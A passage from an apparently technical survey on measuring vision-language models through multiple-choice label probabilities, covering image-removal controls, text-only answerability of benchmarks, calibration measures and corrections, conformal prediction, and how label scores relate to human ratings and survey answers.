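| Right in all three conditions | 16.95% |

The share is 29% (15.25/51.70) when the control is no image and 40% (20.45/51.70) when it is a swapped image. Swapping the image lowered accuracy more than removing it, probably because some swapped images supported a wrong answer. There is no single correct figure, so a tester has to name the control.

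The difference of 20.45 points is the 29.05% of questions on which the right image helped minus the 8.60% on which it hurt. Both rates include luck. A model that guessed at random in every condition would be right with the right image and wrong with the swapped one on 19% of four-option questions ($0.25 \times 0.75$). On 14%, it would be right with the right image and wrong in every other condition. Its accuracy would be the same in every condition, so the share would correctly come out at about zero.

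The choice of control can reverse a conclusion. After Wang fine-tuned the model's language component on similar questions, accuracy with the right image rose slightly, to 52.80%. The difference from the no-image score grew from 15.25 to 16.60 points, which suggests that the model used the images more. But the difference from the swapped-image score shrank from 20.45 to 18.25 points, which suggests that it used them less.

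With label probabilities, a tester can make the same comparison for each option. The tester averages the log-probabilities over the cyclic orders once with the image and once without it, then subtracts:

$$\Delta(c) = \overline{\log q}_{\text{image}}(c) - \overline{\log q}_{\text{no image}}(c)$$

If the additive model holds and the text's support is the same with and without an image, $t_c$ cancels and the ranking depends only on $v_c$. This subtraction resembles PMI, with the image in place of the question. It measures what the image contributed, but it is not necessarily a better way to choose the answer, because the knowledge it subtracts may be relevant.

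The model's confidence is a poor substitute for these comparisons. *LookBack* (2026) scored written responses by the model's confidence in them and found that removing the image or replacing it with a random one could leave the scores largely unchanged.

### How well models score without images

Recent models can answer many questions in popular image benchmarks without the images. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks to five models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and sampled eight answers per question from each. Average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests university subjects. The researchers removed the 40.7% of questions with average accuracy above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions.

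They then removed faulty questions and those that nearly every model could answer with the image. Models scored lower on the remaining 7,262 questions than on the full collection, but the ranking of 27 models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Questions that models can answer from the text alone therefore seem to inflate scores more than they distort rankings, at least among models with such different abilities.

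Counts of questions that at least one model answers correctly without the image need more caution, because guessing inflates them. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), 46.1% of 4,751 questions were answered correctly without the image by at least one of five models. The paper notes that such counts are not very informative for yes/no and multiple-choice questions. If five models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 76% of four-option questions and 97% of yes/no questions. Comparing average accuracy with the accuracy expected from guessing avoids this problem.

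Models do not always score well without images. On the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored between about 1% and 9% from the text alone.

A model's explanation does not show whether its answer came from the image or from the text alone. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that models given no image often described one anyway, and that these descriptions were not noticeably different from descriptions of real images. Naming the dataset in the prompt also raised accuracy significantly. *MIRAGE* takes this as a sign that models have learned the patterns of public benchmarks, partly from test questions in their training data.

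### Images that contradict the text

Removing the image shows what a model can do without it, but not what it does when the image and the text disagree. *VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng et al., 2026) tests this with questions in which the image, the prompt and prior knowledge each support a different answer. For example, a picture may show a drone with eight propellers while the prompt mentions six and ordinary drones have four. These numbers are the three options, so the model's choice indicates which source it followed.

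The benchmark has 300 items with two conflicts each. A model faces the conflicts in an item only if it passes two checks. It must answer correctly when all the sources agree, and it must give the usual answer when it has neither the picture nor the misleading text. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed each source, with the average renormalised label probability after the slash:

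| Vision-language model | Picture | Prompt text | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.7 / 79.5 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 18.2 / 18.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 69.9 / 66.3 | 1.8 / 5.9 | 28.3 / 27.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.9 / 63.2 | 6.5 / 7.1 | 29.6 / 29.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.7 / 55.2 | 10.5 / 11.2 | 33.8 / 33.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 37.6 / 37.7 | 14.7 / 14.8 | 47.7 / 47.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 17.9 / 18.8 | 39.6 / 38.5 | 42.5 / 42.7 |

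In the Qwen3-VL family, larger models followed the misleading prompt much less often, while the influence of prior knowledge fell more slowly and less regularly. The label probabilities showed nearly the same pattern as the choices. They added the most information for Qwen3.8-27B, which rarely chose the number in the prompt but assigned it an average probability of 5.9%.

The figures for prior knowledge may be too high, however, because the usual answer always has label A. Lu and colleagues swap only the labels of the other two answers between the conflicts, and A is also the expected answer in both checks. A model that always chose "A" would pass every check and appear to rely entirely on prior knowledge. Rotating all three options would separate a preference for label A from reliance on prior knowledge.

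In *SDGBiasBench*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which the right answer is less obvious from the picture. The benchmark's 500,000 multiple-choice questions are about health, infrastructure and education in particular regions, such as how many homes have electricity. The model receives local statistics and satellite images, often with street photographs. The options are ranges ordered from worse to better development. The researchers compared four inputs: the question alone, with statistics, with images, and with both.

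Given only the question, the three 7-billion-parameter models had clear defaults. LLaVA-1.5 nearly always chose the most favourable range for infrastructure and education, InstructBLIP tended towards the middle, and Qwen2.5-VL leaned towards the least favourable range for health and infrastructure but the middle one for education. If the ranges always appear in the same order, a preference for a label could look like optimism or pessimism. A single fixed label preference would not explain why Qwen2.5-VL's default changed with the subject, but it could account for part of the pattern.

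Adding images to the statistics changed accuracy little and sometimes lowered it. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models make too little use of the images. That is plausible, but the statistics may already contain most of what the images could show. Measuring how well people or specialised systems do with each input would help to distinguish these explanations.

Their correction, CADE, applies when the model's highest probability is below a threshold. It lowers the score of any option that the model already favours without the images:

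$$\text{score}(c) = \log p_{\text{image}}(c) - \alpha \log p_{\text{statistics}}(c) - \beta \log p_{\text{question}}(c)$$

Here $p_{\text{image}}$ combines the two inputs that include images. The weight $\beta$ is fixed, while $\alpha$ grows when the answers with images and with statistics disagree. In one comparison, CADE raised accuracy from 28% to 53% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 54% to 65% for Qwen2.5-VL. Part of these gains comes from reducing label preference, because the model favors some labels with or without the images and the subtraction removes some of that preference. Running CADE on scores already averaged over the cyclic orders would show how much of the gain comes from the images.

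## Whether the probabilities measure confidence

A label's probability may not match the chance that the answer is right. Testers can check whether it does by comparing the probabilities with how often the answers are right.

### Calibration and its error

A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.9 are right, and likewise for every other probability. If only 70 out of 100 such answers are right, the model is overconfident, because its probability exceeds its accuracy by 0.2.

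The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by probability, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the accuracy in bin $m$ and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is the mean probability. If the model gives another 100 answers a probability of 0.5 and 55 are right, the second gap is 0.05 and the ECE is 0.125.

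A model can have a low ECE even if its probabilities do not separate right answers from wrong ones. If it gave every answer 0.7 and was right 70% of the time, its ECE would be zero, but its probabilities would be no help in finding its mistakes. A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when the probabilities do not help tell right answers from wrong ones and 1 when they separate them perfectly.

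### Why the same answers can give different errors

Renormalised probabilities add up to 1 however small the label mass is, so a forced choice can look confident even when the model was unlikely to write a label. If labels A to D have logits of −3, −6, −6 and −6, and "The" has a logit of 5, the label mass is only about 0.0004, but the renormalised probability of A is 0.87.

In tests by Khan and colleagues, the 3-bit version of the larger text model had 26.6% accuracy and a mean label mass of 0.076. Its highest renormalised probability averaged 0.62, so it was overconfident by about 0.35. But no label's raw probability can exceed the label mass, so by its raw probabilities the same model was underconfident by at least 0.19.

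Temperature also changes the error. It is a number $T$ that divides every logit before the softmax:

$$q_T(\ell \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_\ell / T}}{\sum_{k \in L} e^{z_k / T}}$$

With label logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0, the top label has a probability of 0.98 at temperature 0.5, 0.83 at temperature 1 and 0.58 at temperature 2. The top label is the same at all three temperatures, so accuracy does not change.

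The probabilities also depend on the number of options. If one label's logit leads all the others by 2, its probability is 0.88 with two options, 0.71 with four and 0.45 with ten. Guessing also succeeds less often when there are more options. A model that guesses but gives its answers a probability of 0.9 overstates its accuracy by 0.4 with two options and by 0.8 with ten, so calibration errors from tests with such different numbers of options are not directly comparable.

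Some testers compute the ECE from the probabilities of all the options instead of only the chosen one. If the remaining 0.1 in the first example is split evenly among three other options, this method lowers the ECE from 0.20 to 0.10.

### Label probabilities and stated confidence

A tester can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, compared renormalised label probabilities with stated ones for seven vision-language models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows two of these, MMBench and the harder MMStar, with label probabilities before the slash and stated confidence after it:

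| Vision-language model | ECE, MMBench | ECE, MMStar | AUROC, MMBench | AUROC, MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 0.05 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.27 | 0.90 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.55 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.05 / 0.11 | 0.19 / 0.27 | 0.89 / 0.57 | 0.67 / 0.52 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.89 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.04 / 0.38 | 0.12 / 0.29 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.44 |
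| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.09 / 0.12 | 0.25 / 0.47 | 0.86 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.28 / 0.22 | 0.91 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.13 / 0.08 | 0.44 / 0.19 | 0.89 / 0.78 | 0.66 / 0.62 |

Label probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did for every model, both here and on a third benchmark, ConBench. They were also better calibrated for the open models, but stated confidence was better calibrated for the two GPT models. On MMMU-Pro, a difficult test with up to ten options per question, the five open models' label probabilities had calibration errors between 0.21 and 0.51. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on that test for at least four of the five.

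Qwen2.5-VL-7B's stated confidence on MMBench was probably too low overall, although the paper describes the model as severely overconfident. The paper bases this on an error of 0.38 in the stated confidence, but its precision and recall figures imply that the model was right about 88% of the time. Overconfidence can then account for at most 0.12 of the error, so most of it must be underconfidence. This may be because replies without a stated value counted as 0.5.

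The other case is AI2D, where GPT-4o's label probabilities had an error of 0.55 and GPT-4o-mini's had an error of 0.49. The implied accuracies are only about 21% and 28%. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (Azad, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) reports 68.2% accuracy for GPT-4o-mini on the same benchmark. A mistake in matching labels to options would explain these results better than extreme overconfidence.

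Confidence can also come from repeated sampling. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, asked eight vision-language models 2,012 questions about medical images, a third of them yes-or-no questions. They drew 20 answers per question and used the share that matched the most common answer as the model's confidence. Every model was overconfident, by 0.19 to 0.34. Qwen3-VL-8B had an average confidence of 0.94 but an accuracy of 0.61. Larger models were usually more accurate but no better calibrated, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning against overconfidence reliably helped.

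### What further training does to calibration

Pretraining rewards a model for matching how often each token follows a given text, which tends to produce well-calibrated probabilities. Instruction tuning and preference training instead reward particular replies. Studies of text models from 2022 to 2024 found that these later stages made models overconfident. One proposed cause is that the systems that score replies during preference training give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are right. Another is that this training removes probability from plausible alternatives.

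Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether the training or the chat template was responsible. They read the label probabilities of six open-weight models on MMLU, which has only text questions, in three conditions. The two Gemma 3 models can also take images as input, but this test used none:

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, no template | ECE, tuned, with template | Accuracy, base → tuned with template |
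|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 62.8% → 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 74.0% → 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 67.7% → 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 81.4% → 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 49.5% → 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 73.0% → 74.5% |

On average, tuning raised the error by 0.13 and the template added about 0.03, so tuning was the main cause. The paper says it scored all four options, but the figures for Gemma 3 4B look like errors for the top answer alone. The model had an error of 0.42 at 58% accuracy, as one would expect if nearly every chosen label had a probability close to 1.

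The template matters more when the tester asks how confident the model is in a given answer. Depending on how the tester asked, the same answer received on average 0.16 to 0.27 more confidence when it appeared as the model's own reply than when it was in the user's message.

Tuning does not always harm calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of base and tuned text models on sorting users' requests. Tuning worsened calibration in five pairs and improved it in three, including Qwen2.5-7B, whose calibration error fell from 0.173 to 0.066. That test used the probability of the whole written answer, so the difference from MMLU may come from the scoring method as well as the task. Developers can also limit the damage with label smoothing, which trains a model towards slightly less than full certainty. *Calibrated Language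 Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) used it to reduce the calibration error of text models with almost no effect on accuracy.

The evidence from tests with images is less direct, because the studies mostly compare different tuned models instead of the same model before and after tuning. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the calibration of models' stated confidence on 1,179 closed questions about medical images. A LLaVA model trained for medicine had an average calibration error of 0.44, compared with 0.33 for a general LLaVA model and 0.28 for Molmo-7B. They suggest that specialised training may harm calibration, but MedVLM-R1, a medical model trained by reinforcement learning, had the lowest error, 0.26. None of the four models' stated confidence was much use for finding wrong answers, with AUROCs between 0.49 and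 0.56.

Reasoning training affects stated confidence and answer probabilities differently. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that the stated confidence of o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models trained for visual reasoning, was better calibrated than that of instruction-tuned models. But Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found that the probability of the final answer became less informative when vision-language models reasoned first. They measured how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 1 a perfect one. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about pictures:

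| Version | Accuracy | Ranking by answer probability | Ranking by agreement among ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, direct answer | 63.6% | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Instruct, reasoning first | 70.4% | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Thinking | 80.3% | 0.01 | 0.77 |

As with Licht's ratings, the final tokens probably just repeat the answer the reasoning has already reached, right or wrong. To test this explanation, Welch and colleagues masked every mention of the answer in 3,900 reasoning texts for another dataset and scored the same answers again. The ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

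### Rescaling the probabilities

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence by fitting a temperature to a sample of questions with known answers. In the first example, the model gave its answers a probability of 0.9 but was right only 70% of the time. If the other three options share the remaining 0.1 equally, a temperature of about 1.7 lowers the 0.9 to 0.7. The correction doesn't change which answers the model picks, and it needs no further runs.

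The sample used to fit the temperature has to resemble the questions the tester will apply it to. If the model still gives its answers 0.9 on a harder set but is right on only half of them, a temperature that lowers 0.9 to 0.7 leaves it overconfident by 0.2. The error of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's label probabilities was 0.05 on ScienceQA and 0.36 on MMMU-Pro, so a temperature fitted to ScienceQA would probably correct little of the error on MMMU-Pro.

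Byun and colleagues used a related method, Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from confidence to the chance of being right. For stated confidence on yes-or-no questions, it cut the average error of the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from 0.24 to 0.04. But the curve always rises, so a wrong answer with high confidence still ranks above a right answer with lower confidence, and Qwen3-VL-8B's AUROC stayed at 0.60.

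Improving the ranking requires additional information. Byun and colleagues combined the model's confidence with the difference between its logits for "yes" and "no". For Qwen3-VL-8B, the AUROC on these questions was 0.15 higher than with a version that used a measure of hallucination instead. Dang and colleagues combined label probabilities, stated confidence and the agreement between them. For InternVL3.5-8B on MMMU-Pro, this reduced the error to 0.02, from 0.51 with label probabilities alone and 0.42 with stated confidence alone, but the AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence alone.

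### Sets of answers instead of one probability

Conformal prediction turns the probabilities into a set of options that contains the right answer with a chosen frequency, such as 90%:

1. For each of $n$ questions with known answers, compute a score for the right option, such as 1 minus its probability.
2. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position $\lceil 0.9(n+1) \rceil$ as the threshold.
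3. For each new question, include every option whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. For a question whose options have probabilities of 0.62, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, the set contains the first two.

Azad and colleagues applied this to the label probabilities of 16 vision-language models on six benchmarks covering science, mathematics, medicine and university subjects. They used half of each benchmark to set the threshold and half for testing, and kept the options in their original order, so label preferences remain in the results. They compared three scores. The first is 1 minus the option's probability. The second is the total probability of all options at least as likely as that option. The third uses the difference between the two highest probabilities. The printed formula for the third gives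 every option the same score, which would put all of them in the set or none, so the code must have used a different version.

The table shows averages over the six benchmarks, whose questions had five, six or ten options. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out:

| Vision-language model | Accuracy | Options in the set | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
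| InternVL3 8B | 56.8% | 3.7 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 56.2% | 3.9 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 55.5% | 4.1 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.3% | 4.1 | 0.07 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 32.4% | 4.9 | 1.28 |

Low entropy is a sign of good uncertainty estimates only if the answers are right, but Azad and colleagues treat it as a good sign by itself. An average entropy of 0.07 means the highest probability averaged at least 0.92. Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 27B were right little more than half the time, so both were overconfident by more than 0.35.

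The smaller sets of more accurate models do not show that those models are better calibrated. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-VL 72B had sets of the same average size, although Gemma's entropy was less than a tenth of Qwen's. When a model is often confidently wrong, it gives many of the right options in the first half of the data very low probabilities, and the threshold rises to include them.

Conformal prediction requires labelled questions from the same distribution as the new ones, but not calibrated probabilities. In most cases, the sets contained the right answer at or near the target rate of 90%. Molmo 7B on MathVision reached only 83.7% with one of the scores. With 765 questions in each half, chance would rarely cause such a large shortfall, so the two halves may have differed. The 90% is an average over questions, so sets can contain the right answer more often on easy questions than on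 hard ones. When the probabilities carry little information, the sets become too large to help. On MMMU-Pro, they contained between 7.4 and 9.1 of the ten options on average.

### Averaging over option orders

Averaging probabilities over the cyclic orders can reduce overconfidence without labelled data. When a model strongly favours different contents in different orders, the average gives each only a moderate probability. In the 4-bit version of Khan and colleagues' smaller text model, averaging cut the calibration error from 0.33 to 0.09. The mean top probability fell from 0.68 to 0.39 while accuracy rose from 35% to 48%, so the averaged probabilities were slightly too low. At full precision, the calibration error fell from 0.18 to 0.03 for the smaller model and from 0.24 to 0.08 for the larger one.

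Averaging over option orders only removes overconfidence that shows up as disagreement between orders. If a model gives the same wrong option a probability of 0.95 in every order, the average is still 0.95. The figures apply to mean probabilities. Mean log-probabilities cancel fixed label preferences better, but they usually give more extreme values after renormalisation and may therefore need rescaling.

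### Why a single probability can still be unstable

Calibration describes a group of answers. Suppose a model gives each answer it picks a probability of 0.7, and is right on 90% of questions about photographs and 50% of those about diagrams. If the test has equal numbers of each, the overall calibration error is zero, but 0.7 is too low for photographs and too high for diagrams. A model that does little better than guessing can also have a low calibration error. After order-averaging, the 3-bit version of Khan and colleagues' smaller model had an error of 0.05, with 26% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.52.

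Training a model to be calibrated does not remove this problem. *VL-Calibration* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make vision-language models' stated confidence match their accuracy. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that this training lowered the calibration error but did not tie the stated confidence more closely to the reasoning behind each answer.

A model's high confidence on a question may also disappear after a small change to the model. Khan and colleagues grouped questions by the top option's lead over the second in the full-precision model. In the group with the largest lead, the smaller model's choice almost never changed with the option order. After they rounded the weights to 4 bits, its choices on the same questions differed in 51% of the pairs of orders. For the larger model, the rate rose from 2% to 17%.

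The prompt can have a similar effect, since changing the label symbols or the order of the options can change even a confident answer. In the earlier three-option example, "heron" had a probability of 0.21 in two orders and 0.96 in the third, with the same picture and options. Temperature scaling could make such values correct on average over many questions, but it would not show which value was the model's confidence in "heron".

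## Reading the scores as the model's judgement

Testers can check calibration only on questions with known answers. Some questions have none, such as whether a bowl holds "many" apples or which of two defensible decisions is better. Researchers may read the label probabilities on these questions as what the model judges, prefers or believes, but a misleading score is harder to notice because no answer counts as wrong. A modest version of this interpretation is that the model ranks statements by how well they fit a picture, and that the ranking depends little on how the tester asks.

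### Three tests of vague words

Wong and colleagues compared three ways of measuring how vision-language models use vague quantity words. Their dataset, VAQUUM, contains 1,089 photographs, with 33 for each group of three consecutive object counts. Each photograph has six statements: one with no quantity word, and five like "There are few apples in the image" that use "few", "a few", "some", "many" or "a lot of". They had 203 people each rate the accuracy of 100 photograph-statement pairs, for a total of 20,300 ratings, or about three per pair.

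As the number of objects increased, people rated "many" and "a lot of" higher and "few" and "a few" lower. Ratings of "some" fell less steeply, and ratings of the plain statement hardly changed.

The models took three tests:

1. **Statement probability.** The researchers asked "How would you describe the amount of apples in the image?" and computed the average log-probability per token of each statement as a reply.
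2. **Written rating.** They asked the model to rate each statement's accuracy from 0 to 100. They tried ten prompts and mainly analysed one that listed the multiples of five.
3. **Label scores.** They listed all six statements, asked which was the most accurate, and read the log-probabilities of the labels A to F. They shuffled the statements once for each picture.

The table shows how the results of the first and third tests correlated with people's ratings and with each other:

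| Vision-language model | Correlation between | few | a few | some | many | a lot of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | statement probability and people | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| | label score and people | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| | label score and statement probability | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | statement probability and people | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
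| | label score and people | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| | label score and statement probability | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Molmo | statement probability and people | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.07 | −0.17 | −0.21 |
| | label score and people | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| | label score and statement probability | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.25 | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| InstructBLIP | statement probability and people | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
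| | label score and people | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| | label score and statement probability | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.12 | −0.13 | −0.15 |

The two LLaVA models were moderately consistent. Molmo's label scores for "many" and "a lot of" correlated positively with people's ratings, while its statement probabilities correlated slightly negatively with them. InstructBLIP's label scores and statement probabilities were both unrelated to people's ratings.

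In the second test, InstructBLIP and a fifth model, BLIP-2, generally failed to write a number. The other three gave ratings that clustered at the ends of the scale. They accepted "some" however many objects the picture showed, and rarely accepted "few". In the label test, however, the score for "some" fell as the number of objects grew.

Wong and colleagues conclude that producing a vague quantity word and judging one rely on two different processes. Their results show that the scores depend on the test, but the tests also differ in other ways that could explain this. They use different questions, and only the label test shows the model all the statements at once. When the researchers changed the question alone, to "How would you describe the image?", the LLaVA models' statement probabilities favoured "a lot of" whatever the picture showed, and the resemblance to people disappeared. The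 test measures production with either question, so different results don't necessarily mean that one comes from producing a word and the other from judging it.

The comparison with people has a similar problem, because people rated each statement separately, while the models in the label test had to choose one of six. The comparison would be closer if people also had to choose one.

### Choices and ratings

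Label scores divide a fixed total among the options. If three statements fit a picture equally well and the others do not fit at all, each of the three gets a third, whereas a person rating each statement separately could give all three 95 out of 100. Three statements that fit equally badly would also get a third each if the others did not fit at all. The scores therefore show which statement fits best, but not whether any of them fits well.

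Adding an option changes the score of every other option. If the only options are "many" and "few", and support for "many" is higher by 3, "many" scores 0.95. If the tester adds "a lot of" and it has the same support as "many", both score 0.49. In the additive model, where support for a content does not depend on the other options, the odds between "many" and "few" stay at about 20 to 1. Odds between two options are therefore easier to compare across studies than scores. With a real model, the longer list may also change the support for the original options, so the tester still has to check that the odds stay the same.

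Competition between the options could explain why "some" did well in the ratings and badly in the label test. Suppose the model's support for "some" stays at 2 while its support for "many" rises from 0 to 5 as the number of apples grows. With only these two options, the score for "some" falls from 0.88 to 0.05, but a rating that depended only on the support for "some" would stay the same. Part of the inconsistency between the tests may therefore come from the difference between choosing and rating.

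"Many" and "a lot of" also limit each other's scores. If support for both rises equally with the number of objects, each score approaches 0.5 and stays there. In the study, the number of objects affected the label scores most at low counts. This competition would produce that pattern, but use of the words may also level off for other reasons.

### What trends across images can show

The level of a label score may be arbitrary, but its changes from picture to picture are still largely informative. Each correlation in the table compares different pictures for the same statement, so a constant preference for the phrase "a lot of" doesn't affect it. Shuffling the statements turns label preferences into noise unrelated to the number of objects, and averaging over the 33 pictures in a group makes that noise almost six times smaller ($\sqrt{33} \approx 5.7$). A clear trend with the number of objects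 is therefore good evidence that the picture influences the scores.

For single pictures, the noise can weaken a correlation considerably. If $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance that comes from the pictures and $\sigma_b^2$ the variance that comes from the random labels, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_b^2}}$$

If the two variances are equal, a true correlation of 0.60 shows up as 0.42. The label scores of the LLaVA models and Molmo may therefore correlate with people's ratings more strongly than the table shows. Averaging over all six rotations would remove the effect of fixed label preferences and would take 6,534 passes per model. Averages of only three human ratings are noisy too, which weakens the correlations further. Noise is unlikely to explain InstructBLIP's lack of correlation, because its statement probabilities, which don't involve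 labels, were also unrelated to people's ratings.

A trend does not always show what the model is responding to. The score for "some" could fall only because the scores for competing answers rise. Pictures with more objects may also differ in other ways, such as having smaller objects packed more closely together. A model that responded to texture could then appear to judge number.

### Survey questions

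Much of the early evidence on questions without an answer key comes from surveys given to text-only models. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. They measured the models' renormalised label probabilities, first with the answers in their original order and then averaged over many orders.

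With the answers in their original order, how evenly a model spread its probability depended more on the model than on the question. Census respondents split almost evenly on the question about sex, while most answered "No" when asked whether they had given birth in the past year, but the models spread their probability to a similar degree on both questions. Every model also had a substantial bias involving the label A, especially models with a few billion parameters or fewer. GPT-2 could appear to represent a population with far too many women or far too few, depending on the order of the answers.

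After averaging, the base models' answers were close to an even split on every question. The instruction-tuned models' answers were further from an even split, but not reliably closer to the census. GPT-4's answers were the closest to people's, but they were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A model whose answers are split almost evenly among the options will seem to agree most with whichever group of people is split most evenly. Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that base models were most aligned with moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, in the same opinion polls, these were the groups whose answers were closest to an even split. The apparent agreement may therefore reflect how evenly these groups answered more than it reflects the models' opinions. Similarly, a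 vision-language model whose label scores hardly depend on the picture could look most like the group whose members disagree most with each other about what the picture shows.

However, a model may prefer one answer even if all the answers have about the same average probability. If it gives label A a probability close to 1 in every order, the averages will be about equal because each answer has label A equally often. Averaging log-probabilities could still reveal a preference in such a model. This problem applies mainly to the small models, which had the strongest label bias.

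People's survey answers also depend on the order of the options, so models that learned from human text might have similar biases. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* with nine text-only models and 2,578 pairs of questions, each made up of an original question and a changed version. They sampled 50 one-token answers to each question.

In written surveys, people tend to favour options near the top of a list. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, three models changed in the direction the study counts as human-like, four changed in the opposite direction, and two showed no significant change. The study's printed formula does not match its description of a preference for the top, so it is uncertain which direction is human-like, but the models disagree with each other either way.

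When the researchers removed the middle option from a scale, six of the nine models chose the mild options on either side of it significantly more often, as people do. But all nine models also changed their answers significantly in response to some spelling changes, such as typing errors and swapped letters, that do not affect people's answers.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) examined how answers to different questions go together. Among people, for example, support for one policy may go with opposition to another. The study sampled answers from text-only models to 193 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their values. It compared a model told to answer as a member of a group, such as Germans or conservatives, with versions trained on text written by such groups. The trained versions came closer to people's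 answers on individual questions. The instructed model came slightly closer to the way people's answers go together, but neither reproduced it well.

This check has to compare separate questions. Within one question, a rise in the score for "many" must lower the score of at least one other option, so a fall in the score for "few" does not show that the model understands the two words as opposites.

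### Ordered scales

When models rate something on a scale, they may use only a few of its levels. *More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with nine text-only "direct-decision" models, which take a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and return a probability for each answer without writing anything. Unlike the survey questions, the tasks had reference answers, so the researchers could check how widely the models should have spread their choices.

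They measured the effective number of levels in use:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{j} r_j \log r_j\Big)$$

Here $r_j$ is the share of choices that fall on level $j$. A model that uses four levels equally often has an effective number of 4, even if the scale has ten.

On 36 datasets with ordered levels, the models' choices covered on average about 60% to 76% as many effective levels as the reference answers. On four datasets with unordered categories, such as topics, the figure was 87% to 102%. Shuffling the levels reduced the shortfall but did not remove it, so position bias cannot fully explain it. The favoured level also differed between models and datasets.

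Finer scales made the problem worse. The researchers divided the same ratings into scales of 2 to 14 levels, keeping the reference answers almost evenly spread. All nine models had a larger gap between the effective numbers at 14 levels than at 2. For JEV 1.13, the gap grew from 4% to 46%.

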